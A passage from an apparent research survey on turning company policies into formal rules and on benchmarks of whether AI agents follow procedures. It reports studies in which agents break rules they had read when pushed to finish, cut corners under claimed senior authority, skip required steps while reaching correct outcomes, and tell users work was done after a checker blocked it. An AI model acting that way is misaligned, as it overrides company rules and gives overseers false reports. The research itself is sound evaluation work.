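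Execution probably matters most, because it exposes mistakes. Staff work around a deadlock in a diagram that is only used as a reference, but when an engine runs the same diagram, claims pile up and someone soon complains. The software also has to change when the work changes, or people can't do their jobs, whereas a drawing can go out of date without anyone noticing. However, the three features tend to occur together, because narrow rules are cheaper to automate and automation creates records, so these cases can't show how much each feature contributes.

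They also don't guarantee success. The Defense Travel System, which the Department of Defense introduced in the mid-1990s, handles a single subject, records its transactions and processes the payments itself. It paid out an average of $6.1 billion a year between 2016 and 2018. But GAO reports that, over the decades, the system displayed flights incorrectly, allowed unauthorised premium-class travel and processed improper payments.

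The department then tried to replace it with commercial software called MyTravel, starting with a prototype that used a simplified version of its travel rules. It made MyTravel mandatory for some offices in October 2022 and abandoned it seven months later. GAO attributes this to four problems, none of them to do with notation: a lack of central leadership, poor programme management, too little effort to understand what the offices involved needed, and inconsistent involvement of key users in setting requirements.

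Travel is a narrow subject only in comparison with everything else the department does. A better measure of narrowness is how many of the facts a rule depends on are already in the system. The payment block on an invoice depends on a delivery and a few amounts, all of which the system holds, but whether someone needed a premium seat can depend on circumstances that no field records.

Even a rule that passes this test can fail if the people applying it misunderstand what they are approving. In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its procedure required one person to enter the payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it. To keep the loan's principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields on a screen, but they filled in only one, and all three believed this was enough.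 The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not the amount, and Citibank sent the lenders nearly $900 million.

Every required step took place in the right order, so a conformance check would have found nothing wrong. The three approvals gave little protection because the approvers shared a mistaken idea of what the screen did. A company that has a person approve Agent 7's payments faces the same risk unless the approval screen shows exactly how much will leave the company's account and who will receive it.

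## Translating written policy into formal rules

Few company policies are as easy to enforce as SAP's check on changed bank details. Most are written in prose, with exceptions and vague words such as "reasonable" and "promptly". Before software can enforce such a policy, someone has to rewrite it as formal rules. The case for formal models depends on this work being affordable and on the rules keeping the policy's meaning.

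### Encoding a regulation by hand

Guido Governatori's logic ranks rules and tracks what a company must do after a violation. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) describes how his team used it in 2012 to translate the complaints section of an Australian consumer protection code for telecommunications companies. The section has about 100 clauses and uses about 120 defined terms. The team translated it into 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms, using 223 basic propositions.

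One short passage shows where the extra rules come from. A supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone, and within two working days if it arrives by email. The supplier can meet the first duty only when the customer makes the complaint, but can meet the second at any time between the email's arrival and the deadline. If it misses the deadline, it has broken the code but must still acknowledge the complaint. A translator has to settle each of these points, although the code's author may never have thought about them separately.

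The telecommunications company in the study had no process models, so the researchers drew them with its staff. Governatori's software, Regorous, then followed every path through each process and checked it against the rules. The largest process had 41 tasks and took about 40 seconds to check. The software found breaches the company already knew about and others that were new to its analysts, who agreed they were genuine. These results are stronger evidence than a made-up example. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a systematic review, covers the study and demonstrations on simpler material, such as a basic purchasing process.

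Some of the translation happens outside the formal rules. The code also requires suppliers to resolve complaints fairly. A formal rule can express this as a proposition such as "resolved fairly", but Regorous relies on an analyst's notes to determine what each task achieves. If the analyst attaches "resolved fairly" to the task "Resolve complaint", every path complies. The analyst has then decided what counts as fair, perhaps without much thought.

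Experienced coders reportedly encode four or five pages of legal text a day, and many burn out. At that rate, a 20-page expense policy would take about a week. Most companies could spend a week on a policy that controls payments, but not on every procedure they have, especially as procedures change. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to forecast how long encoding takes. Their forecast depends on the length of the text, how far its cross-references lead, and how well the coder knows the law and the method. An expense policy refers to few other documents, so its cross-references should take less work than a statute's.

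### Three people, one text

In late 2020, Australian researchers asked three legally trained assistants to encode the same four sections of the country's Copyright Act without conferring. The following week, the assistants spent two hours agreeing on a list of terms and then separately encoded three other sections. The researchers measured how many propositions and rules each pair of coders had in common, both before and after tidying up differences in naming, tense and structure:

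| | Shared propositions | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, no agreed terms | 4.3% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.6% | 16.9% |
| Week 2, agreed terms | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.9% | 38.7% |

The raw figures overstate the disagreement, because one coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, with the same effect. The sections also differed from week to week, and three people are a very small sample. Still, a two-hour meeting about vocabulary seems to have helped a lot, which supports the view that a company should define its terms before it writes rules.

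Some of the differences affected the meaning. The Act lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether someone has copied a work fairly for research or study. One of the three coders recorded these as facts rather than duties. One also treated "research or study" as a single purpose, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately.

Cristani and colleagues warn about conditions that coders leave out because they seem obvious. They ask coders to test their rules by encoding some scenarios, deciding each one themselves, and comparing their decisions with the software's. This catches slips, such as a missing exception, but is less likely to catch a misreading, because a coder who misunderstood the text will probably judge the scenario wrongly too. A company would do better to have someone else decide the test cases, preferably someone who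 has handled real cases.

Mistakes in encoded rules can be expensive because software repeats them in every case. Australia's "robodebt" system matched data automatically to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Its rules contained legal errors, and the government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts before settling a class action for more than A$1.8 billion.

### Language models as process modellers

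Language models can now produce a first draft of a process model in minutes. In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called BEF4LLM and used it to test how well 17 open language models turned 105 written process descriptions into BPMN diagrams. Each model attempted every description five times, with one chance per attempt to repair a file that did not meet the BPMN format. The researchers scored the valid diagrams on how well they followed BPMN's rules, how easy they were to understand, and how closely they resembled an expert's diagram of the same process.

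Many attempts failed simply because the file was invalid. Six models, most of them small, produced so few valid files that Lauer and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Among the other eleven, Llama 3.3 70B produced a valid file 97% of the time, and the rest did so between 31% and 79% of the time. Engineers can avoid much of this problem by having models write in a simpler format that a program then converts to BPMN, as Licardo, Tanković and Etinger (2025) did in *BPMN Assistant*. This was more reliable and made it much easier for the models to edit existing diagrams, but new diagrams were no closer to the reference versions.

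Lauer and colleagues also asked five consultants to draw diagrams from nine descriptions in German, and gave the same descriptions to the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultants and the best model scored:

| | BPMN rules | Ease of understanding | Resemblance to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The consultants' score for resemblance is surprisingly low for people with years of experience. One likely reason is that the measure compares labels and structure with a single reference diagram. A diagram loses points for "verify receipts" where the reference has "check documents", so a faithful diagram in different words can score as low as a wrong one. By these measures, a good open model draws diagrams about as well as a consultant, but the scores don't measure whether either kept the meaning of the text.

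The models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a commercial model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A company using a current model should expect fewer invalid files, but it would still need a way to check their meaning.

### Checking one translation against another

The researchers who built MENTOR, the system that reminds agents of open duties, have tried to automate part of that check. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, turn manuals into tests of whether an agent followed the procedure. In their running example, a manual for buying hardware requires staff to use items from the warehouse before ordering new ones. The system works as follows:

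1. A program splits the manual into passages, a language model finds references between them, and the program selects a group of passages.
2. The language model writes a scenario based on those passages. For instance, an employee wants a particular monitor, and the warehouse has one in stock.
3. The model writes checks for the agent's trace. The agent must look at the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor, and it must not create a purchase order.
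4. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same passages, which sets out when an agent may use each tool and what the tool changes. An agent may assign someone to fetch an item only if the item is in stock.
5. A solver, a program that searches for values that make logical formulas true, looks for a trace that passes the checks but uses a tool when the world model does not allow it. Such a trace suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict.
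6. The language model decides which of the two is wrong and proposes a repair, and the solver searches again, for up to five rounds.
7. The solver then takes each check in turn and looks for a trace that the world model allows and that fails only this check. The language model decides whether to drop the check as too strict.

Human reviewers can settle the cases that remain. With GPT-5.4 as the language model, the system generated 703 tests in six domains, and 285 of them (41%) entered the final set. The share ranged from 26% for an airline cabin safety manual of more than 16,000 words to 71% for an airline's customer service policy of about 1,300 words. The researchers did not check how many of the rejected tests were sound, so these figures are not accuracy rates.

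The solver proves that traces of up to 16 tool calls contain no conflict of the kinds it searches for between the checks and the world model. It compares neither with the manual, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not certify compliance with the original document. Suppose a language model reads "nobody may approve their own claim" as referring only to the person who submitted the claim, in both the checks and the world model. The two then agree, and Agent 7 passes the test when it approves a claim it filled in for Lena.

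Anand and colleagues inspected every test the system had accepted and found no invention that appeared in both versions. They removed 12 tests for other faults, such as requiring an argument to match an exact string. The lack of shared inventions is encouraging, but an inspector who misread a phrase the same way the model did would not notice the error.

The conflicts the solver finds may be more useful to a company than the tests that pass. Two translations of the same passage may disagree because one contains a mistake or because the passage has two reasonable meanings. MANTRA has a language model choose which version to repair. That is acceptable for producing tests in bulk, but in a live expense system it would let the model decide company policy without anyone at the company knowing there was a choice.

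### Gaps in a customer service policy

Ambiguous policies also distort tests of agents. In the benchmark tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers under a written policy, and what each agent did is compared with one expected outcome. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines whether the policy determines that outcome in two parts of the benchmark.

Cao first went through each clause, with some help from AI, and looked for uncovered situations, missing edge cases, unstated assumptions and unclear combinations of rules. He then studied 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, four per model on each of 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. He found 17 points at which a competent agent could defend more than one action, 15 of them in the airline policy. His catalogue sorts them by type:

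| Type of gap | Example from the airline policy | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered situation | Agents may not modify a basic economy flight, but no rule covers cancelling it and booking another | 4 |
| Missing edge case | A rule on compensation covers customers who want to change or cancel a delayed flight, but not those who want only compensation | 6 |
| Undefined condition | Customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but no rule fixes exactly when that period begins and ends | 4 |
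| Unclear combination | Customers may upgrade a basic ticket, but no rule settles whether they may then change the flight | 3 |

A fifth type, clear rules that contradict each other, has no confirmed example. The only candidate turned out to be a task whose expected answer was wrong under any interpretation.

Five of the 17 gaps affected the runs, in seven of the 50 airline tasks. The models did worse on those seven:

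| Model | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |
| Average | 37% | 51% |

The models' results also varied about 1.6 times as much between repeated runs on the affected tasks. GPT-5 was the strongest model on the other tasks, but its performance dropped the most on these seven, which Cao takes as a sign that the tasks are ambiguous and not merely hard.

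The gap between 37% and 51% probably overstates the effect of ambiguity. A task could count as affected only if at least one run had failed, which lowers the average for that group. Some of the failures also had other causes. On one task about compensation, all four of Kimi's runs failed before the model reached the decision. On another, Mistral failed three times because it stated a restriction correctly and then violated it.

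The evidence for real ambiguity is stronger where people disagreed about what the policy meant. The airline's policy lets agents offer a customer with a delayed flight a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In the original benchmark, the correct action was to issue the certificate even if the customer kept the flight. In a revised version, tau3-bench, the policy is the same but the correct action is to refuse. In one GPT-5 run on the original version, the agent changed the flights first because it thought it had to, then issued a certificate for the expected $150. It scored zero because the flights no longer matched the expected record.

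The retail policy also has two gaps, but they did not affect any of the retail tasks. The policy allows an agent to call the tool for modifying an order only once, but does not specify whether a failed call counts. It also leaves unclear whether a customer may cancel or return an order after modifying it. The software blocks further changes once an order has been modified, so the agents never had to choose an interpretation in either case.

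Cao suggests that a gap causes trouble when a policy is too complicated for its tools to enforce. The airline's tools do not check whether a customer is eligible to cancel or to receive compensation, and its rules depend on each other much more than the shop's do. But the audit covers only two domains, and the more complicated policy also has the weaker tools, so the audit can't show whether the complexity or the tools cause the trouble. Separating the two would require testing a complicated policy with strict tools, or a simple one with loose tools.

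### Upgrading a fare to change the flight

Two of the affected tasks depend on the same pair of rules. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but it lets any customer, including one with a basic economy ticket, change cabin without changing the flights. After an upgrade, the ticket is no longer in basic economy, so the ban on flight changes may no longer apply.

In the first task, Ivan Rossi has three basic economy seats from Newark to Los Angeles via Miami. He wants a nonstop flight on the same day and will pay for an upgrade if he has to. The agent is expected to upgrade the booking with its existing flights, then change the flights. In the second task, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund and then for a different date. The agent is expected to refuse, and the benchmark penalised agents that upgraded the ticket and then changed the date.

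Leaving other conditions aside, a formal rule for changing the flights on reservation r could take either of two forms:

```
(A) MayChangeFlights(r) ↔ ¬BasicEconomyNow(r)
(B) MayChangeFlights(r) ↔ ¬BasicEconomyWhenBooked(r)
```

Under (A), the upgrade lifts the ban, whereas under (B) the original fare still counts. The two rules give different results only for bookings that a customer moved into or out of basic economy after purchase, and a solver could find such a case immediately. The agents also disagreed about upgraded bookings. GPT-5 told Rossi that he had to upgrade before he could change the flights, while Kimi treated the upgrade as allowed but the ban as still in force. Only one of the 12 runs on his task succeeded, compared with six of the 12 on the other task.

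Someone responsible for fares has to choose between (A) and (B), because the solver cannot determine which rule the airline wants and the purpose of the ban could support either. If the airline mainly wants customers to pay for flexibility, (A) makes sense, because Rossi pays for the upgrade. If it wants to stop people from buying the cheapest ticket and paying for flexibility only when their plans change, it needs (B).

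tau3-bench avoided the choice by changing how the customers behave. Rossi now asks for the upgrade first and the new flight second, while the other customer refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. The two cases are compatible under (A), since a customer who refuses the upgrade still has a basic economy ticket, although Cao describes them as opposite answers to the same question. The revised benchmark has therefore adopted (A) for Rossi's case, but an agent that reads only the policy cannot know this.

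Cao would instead add a sentence to the policy telling agents not to suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for it. This would produce the expected answers in both revised tasks, but only customers who already know about the upgrade would get the new flight. An airline might accept that, but adding the sentence would be as much a commercial decision as a clarification.

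### Who chooses the reading

Writing a policy formally makes these choices explicit, because (A) and (B) can't both be the rule, but it doesn't give the translator the authority to make them. For a statute, that authority belongs to the courts. Australian courts rule only on actual disputes, so people who encode legislation there can't ask a court in advance whether their reading is correct. A company can settle such questions much more easily, because the translator can email whoever is responsible for its expense policy.

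The policy's owner need not read logic. Two people, or two different language models, could translate the policy separately, and a solver could look for cases in which the results differ. The owner would then get a concrete question, such as "Agent 7 filled in this claim for Lena. May it also approve the claim?" The translators should be as different as possible, since the solver can't reveal an assumption they share. The company should also add each answer to the written policy, or staff and software will follow different rules.

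The number of questions could vary widely. Cao found 15 gaps in an airline policy of about 1,300 words and two in a retail policy of nearly 1,200. A 20-page expense policy with 400 words a page would have about 90 gaps at the first rate and about 14 at the second. Many of these gaps may never come up, as 12 of the 17 that Cao found affected none of the runs.

Tools that resolve an ambiguity in the written policy, like those in the retail tasks, enforce one interpretation of it. An engineer who makes the system reject a second change to an order has decided what "once" means, possibly without having seen the policy. The agents then behave consistently and the benchmark shows no problem, but a customer whose first change failed because of a typing error may be treated in a way nobody at the company intended.

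Formal rules should leave terms such as "reasonable" undefined, because applying them calls for judgement in each case. The assistants who encoded the Copyright Act marked such terms with an asterisk to show that a person had to interpret them. An expense system could similarly send claims that depend on such terms to a handler, and automatically apply the rules whose meaning the company has settled.

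## Whether AI agents follow the procedures they are given

After the company settles what its expense policy means, Agent 7 still has to follow it, and a correct payment doesn't prove that it did. Early tests of agents often missed skipped steps. Tau-bench, from 2024, gives an agent a customer-service policy in prose and mainly checks the company's database after the conversation. As *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, tau-bench's creators acknowledged that an agent could pass after processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. SOPBench, the 2025 test set that ContrAgent's developers used, also checks whether the agent completed the required steps, and it revealed runs that reached the correct outcome through an incorrect procedure. Newer benchmarks measure how common such runs are.

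### Correct outcomes, broken procedures

If a customer disputes a payment by phone and the bank also wants the complaint in writing, a US rule called Regulation E requires the bank to tell the customer so and give an address. An agent that files the dispute without mentioning this leaves the same database record as one that does. Yu and colleagues call such a run a false-pass, because the result is right but the agent skipped a required step.

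Their benchmark, CXBench, has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses the organisation's software. One program checks the final records. Another applies fixed rules to the log, for instance on the order of events, and a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) judges the conversation against a checklist. Seven models attempted each task once:

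| Model | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| All 840 runs | 69.3% | 13.8% |

In 55.5% of all runs, the agent appeared to succeed but had broken a requirement. These false passes made up four out of five apparent successes. In banking, 94.3% of runs ended with the right records, but only 5.7% also met every requirement.

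A run fails if it misses even one minor item. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 82% of the time would meet all ten in only about 14% of runs. The agents also worked from policy instructions written for them, not from the full grading criteria, so they may not have known exactly what some checks required. One ordering rule in insurance came from an institution's own workflow rather than the regulations, and agents broke it in 47 of the false-passes. The low score therefore shows that agents rarely complete a regulated conversation without a fault, but not that most of the faults were serious.

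### What the fixed rules missed

Of the 466 false-passes, the language-model judge alone caught 329, the fixed rules alone caught 38, and both caught the other 99. The fixed rules therefore missed 71%. This seems discouraging for specifying an agent's behaviour with Declare constraints.

However, fixed rules could have done some of the judge's work. In a banking task, one item on the judge's checklist is whether the customer explicitly confirmed a particular transaction before the agent submitted the form. A fixed rule could check this if the software logged each confirmation with its transaction number. In one insurance run, the judge flagged that the agent had not looked up existing claims before a later check. That required order is a simple precedence constraint. The figure of 329 measures what CXBench's fixed rules missed, and better rules with better logs would have caught more.

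A company can also change the work so that fixed rules cover more of it. If the software sends the Regulation E notice itself, in approved wording, the log shows whether the customer received it. Some requirements will still need a judge. For example, no list of forbidden phrases will cover every way an agent can promise a customer a refund.

The judge makes mistakes too. A software engineer reviewed 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini and agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts, but would also have failed 10 of the 33 runs the judge had passed, so the judge was slightly too lenient overall on these runs. Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Using GPT-6 Astra as the judge for six of the models changed the overall pass rate only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

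### Who submits the form

In CXBench's standard mode, the agent drafts a form, the customer confirms it, and the software submits it if the key fields match what the customer confirmed. Yu and colleagues compared this with a mode in which GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself. The share of runs with both a correct outcome and a correct process fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, which seems to be strong evidence for leaving submission to the software.

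Most of that gap comes from the scoring. One check fails any run in which the agent submits a form directly, although the second mode is designed to allow this. When Yu and colleagues removed only that check, the score for direct submission rose to 7.5%. When they removed all the checks specific to submission, it reached 18.3%, and the remaining difference of 2.5 percentage points could easily be chance. This suggests that controlling submission does little to help agents meet the other requirements, such as disclosures. But the removed checks included whether the customer had confirmed the form before submission, which is a real safeguard, so the result doesn't show that agents can safely submit forms on their own.

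Yu and colleagues write that they scored both modes on the same 120 recorded runs, without rerunning the agent or the simulated customer. If so, the experiment compares two ways of scoring the same behaviour and can't show whether an agent acts differently when it has the power to submit. Identical recordings would also make it hard to explain why the share of correct outcomes differs between the modes (64.2% and 67.5%).

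### Stronger models

More capable models also produce false-passes. Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026), in *BABA-Bench*, tested 14 models as patient advocates, who help people obtain care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. They built 47 simulated cases from real ones. Software checks each action as the agent takes it. The agent needs permission for some actions, such as the patient's consent before it shares records, and must have confirmed any fact it uses. No language model grades the runs. Each model tried every case three times, and these are six of the 14:

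| Model | Correct outcome | Also followed the procedure | Correct outcomes that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.7% | 36.9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.3% | 49.6% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.3% | 29.8% | 22% |

Across all 14 models in BABA-Bench, 28% of the runs with a correct outcome broke a rule, compared with 80% in CXBench. Better models may explain part of the difference. The grading may also contribute, because BABA-Bench leaves out 134 rules of conduct that require someone to interpret the conversation. CXBench's fixed rules alone would have flagged 137 of its 582 successful runs, or 24%.

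Claude Opus 5 reached the right outcome most often, but it broke a rule in the process about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. An employer that compared only their outcomes would be misled about their reliability, although the differences in full compliance among the top models are within the margin of error.

Vasudevan and colleagues also gave two models a known safe route through each case. Full compliance rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. These models can evidently carry out a valid procedure when given one. But each route was worked out for a particular case, and a company's policy is much more general, so Agent 7 would still have to work out what the policy requires for a claim nobody has seen before.

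### Rules that agents read and then break

An agent may also break a rule it has read and understood. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) places agents in simulated organisations with internal documents, chat and work software. A user assigns a task and leaves, and the agent can finish it only by breaking a rule. For example, the company's rules may require two people to sign off every payment, while the payment software lists only one signature for a particular payment. The agent should do what it can, leave that payment alone and report back.

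Lee and colleagues put the same rule either in the user's request or in an internal document that the request pointed to. They also ran each task with and without pressure to finish. Under pressure, the instructions told the agent to see the task through to completion, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average rates at which 12 open models broke the rule:

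| Where the rule was | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the agent had opened the rule before it first used any work software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed a sample of these runs and found that in 87 of 98, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents mostly justified the violation by citing the user's goal. One agent noted that an emergency option was meant for re-sending payments a bank had returned, then used it for something else.

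Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Not all language models have this weakness, then, but an employer can't assume that its own model lacks it. If the expense policy sits in a shared folder, Agent 7 may give it less weight than Lena's request to get her claim paid. The company can repeat the most important rules in the agent's instructions and have software enforce those that protect money.

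Pressure from people has a similar effect. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAC-Bench, a benchmark in which agents receive workplace requests that pressure them to cut corners. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 3.5. Under combined pressure from rank and urgency, the models still completed most tasks but broke many more rules. Among the six models tested on each form of pressure separately, a claim to senior authority had the largest effect, cutting average compliance roughly in half.

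An executive may have the power to waive a rule, so an agent shouldn't ignore everyone who claims that power. It needs a way to check such claims, and the ontologies of roles and authority can supply one.

Zhao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o in four agent frameworks. A single agent that reasoned before each action complied most often, while a hierarchy of agents completed the most tasks and complied least. A framework that has agents work through standard operating procedures came between the two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents given only part of a job lose track of the rules that apply to the whole job. The frameworks differ in many other ways, though, so the test can't isolate the effect of the procedures.

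### One step at a time

JourneyBench tests more directly whether structure helps. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to draft procedures for online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications as graphs, which contact-centre staff then reviewed. Each node is a task, and the arrows show the conditions for moving between tasks, such as an acceptable risk level. One agent received the whole procedure in its prompt as a series of if-then statements, along with every tool. The other received one task at a time with only the tools for that task, and a separate program used the results to choose the next task.

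An agent scores zero for a conversation if it omits a tool call, adds one or makes one in the wrong order. Otherwise its score is the share of details it passed to the tools correctly. GPT-4o's average scores were:

| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The customer lacks some information | 0.31 | 0.53 |

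For GPT-4o, the structure helped only when something went wrong, because an agent with the whole procedure often carried on regardless. If the expense system failed to load Lena's receipts, for example, that agent might approve the claim anyway, whereas an agent using the structure would not yet have the tool to approve it.

GPT-4o mini, given one task at a time, scored 0.65 across the benchmark, higher than GPT-4o given the whole procedure (0.56). Switching from the whole procedure to one task at a time raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 0.25 to 0.58 and Llama 3.3's from 0.25 to 0.33, and both improved even when no tool failed. All four models are old, and current ones may recover from a failed tool much better. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design to handle more than 6,000 customer calls a day, so it is at least practical.

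The step-by-step agent had less to read and fewer tools to misuse. JourneyBench changed both at once, so it can't show which helped.

### Adding an outside checker

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) leaves the agent free to choose its steps but checks any proposed action that would change a record. A second language model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that action, then either allows the action or blocks it and explains what is missing.

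The checker reads the conversation because many rules depend on it. In the airline policy of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, 29 of 43 requirements depend on the dialogue or on what earlier tool calls returned. A booking with the customer's consent and one without it can look identical to a program that sees only the booking. ToolGuard, an earlier system, uses such programs. These are the shares of the 50 airline tasks that each agent got right in all four attempts:

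| Agent | Policy in the prompt only | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents less reliable by blocking legitimate actions. PolicyGuard helped all three, but each gained only three to six tasks. All six of GPT-5.4's additional successes were on requests it should refuse. It still got only five of the 26 permitted tasks right every time, though Cao's audit suggests that some failures under this policy may come from defensible readings of it. GPT-5.4 reached 50% when asked to review its own actions with the same checklist, so a separate checker seems to add some benefit over self-review.

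In a later system, *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), the checker also has a map. GPT-5.4 turned each tau2-bench policy into a workflow graph, which the researchers compared with the text by hand. Before the agent answers each message from the customer, the checker works out where the conversation stands in the graph and tells the agent the next required step. To find out which part of the design mattered, they tested GPT-5.4 with the graph alone and with the checker alone:

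| What GPT-5.4 had | Airline | Retail | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Checker with the policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Checker with the text and the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

These figures again count tasks completed correctly in all four attempts. Giving the agent the graph to read helped little, and in retail it made results considerably worse. The graph helped when a separate model kept track of the agent's position in it. The benefit was largest in telecommunications, where 54% of the policy's requirements prescribe an order, compared with about 4% in retail. The retail result above comes from 40 tasks; on all 114, the complete system beat the ordinary prompt by less than two percentage points.

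Two of the researchers also drew up a list of required steps for the telecommunications tasks and checked the conversations against it. The ordinary agent reached the right outcome and passed every applicable check in 17.5% of runs, compared with 13.1% for PolicyGuard and 56.2% for PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard inspects only actions that change records, so it misses cases where the agent recommends a repair before diagnosing the fault.

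PolicyGuide only advises the agent. It removes the first unauthorised change that the agent attempts after each customer message, but it does not stop a second attempt. A company could use PolicyGuide's graph to organise investigations but would need a stricter control on payments.

### Where enforcement helps

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) is the best-controlled comparison of advice and enforcement. In it, an agent manages a procurement project for a user who asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent should carry out each step when the user asks for it and the steps it depends on are complete, and repeat a step only if the user orders a repeat. A typical mistake is to place an order again because the user mentions it again.

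The researchers kept the projects and the model the same and changed how information about finished, blocked and cancelled steps reached the agent. It had only the conversation, an accurate checklist, a direct instruction on each turn, or that instruction plus a gate that rejected invalid actions. The table gives the share of ten-step projects without a single error:

| How the agent learned the state | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
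|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The gate made the weaker agents as reliable as the stronger one. Once Qwen3-235B could reason before each turn, the gate no longer clearly outperformed the instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, needed neither when it could reason. With only the conversation, it completed 16 of 32 projects without error, and all 32 after the researchers added a sentence to the brief explaining that each step happens only once.

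Enforcement can also make an agent worse. In another test, the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a task had become due. For Qwen3.6-35B, a list of open tasks raised the score from 63% to 72%, but a gate that enforced a language model's judgement of what was due lowered it to 55%. The gate blocked about 22 choices per run, and 17 of them were correct. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, however, a gate that enforced the policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It changed nothing for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely tried anything the gate could block.

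For the expense process, this supports enforcing rules that depend only on recorded facts, such as whether someone has approved a claim. A gate that decides whether a hotel bill is reasonable would force its own mistakes on the agent. The company should also make sure the agent knows when the gate has refused an action. In one configuration, 70 of 86 replies after a refusal implied that the work was done, so an agent could tell Lena that the company had paid her when it hadn't. Notifying the agent immediately eliminated these false reports.

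### Retrieving rules and training on them

A large company has too many policies to put in every prompt. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* proposes splitting them into "process atoms", each with one rule, the situations it applies to and its purpose. Software finds the atoms that fit the current task and adds them to the agent's context. Researchers at SAP Signavio, which develops process software, tested this with an agent that handles purchase requests under 11 rules spread over several documents:

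| What the agent received | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company rules | 30% | 30% |
| Passages from a text search | 70% | 80% |
| Matching process atoms | 88% | 95% |

The percentages are the share of correct decisions across ten scenarios, each run four times. Every purchase needs a cost centre, but the text search missed the finance policy containing this rule because a request for notebooks doesn't resemble it, so the agent approved the request. Most of the remaining errors with atoms were refusals of valid requests, because the software had extracted one rule with too wide a scope.

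The experiment is too small to establish the size of the benefit. It also did not test giving the agent all the documents, which the researchers consider unrealistic for a large enterprise. With only nine documents, that comparison would have been easy to run, and it would have shown whether the atoms helped the agent apply the rules or only helped it find them.

A company that can train its own model can also train it to follow procedures. Elkoussy and Perez used their temporal rules as a training reward, which improved both accuracy and compliance, including on types of question left out of the training. This worked for rules that a program can check on a trace, but it is unclear whether it would teach an agent to read receipts properly.

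### The comparison nobody has made

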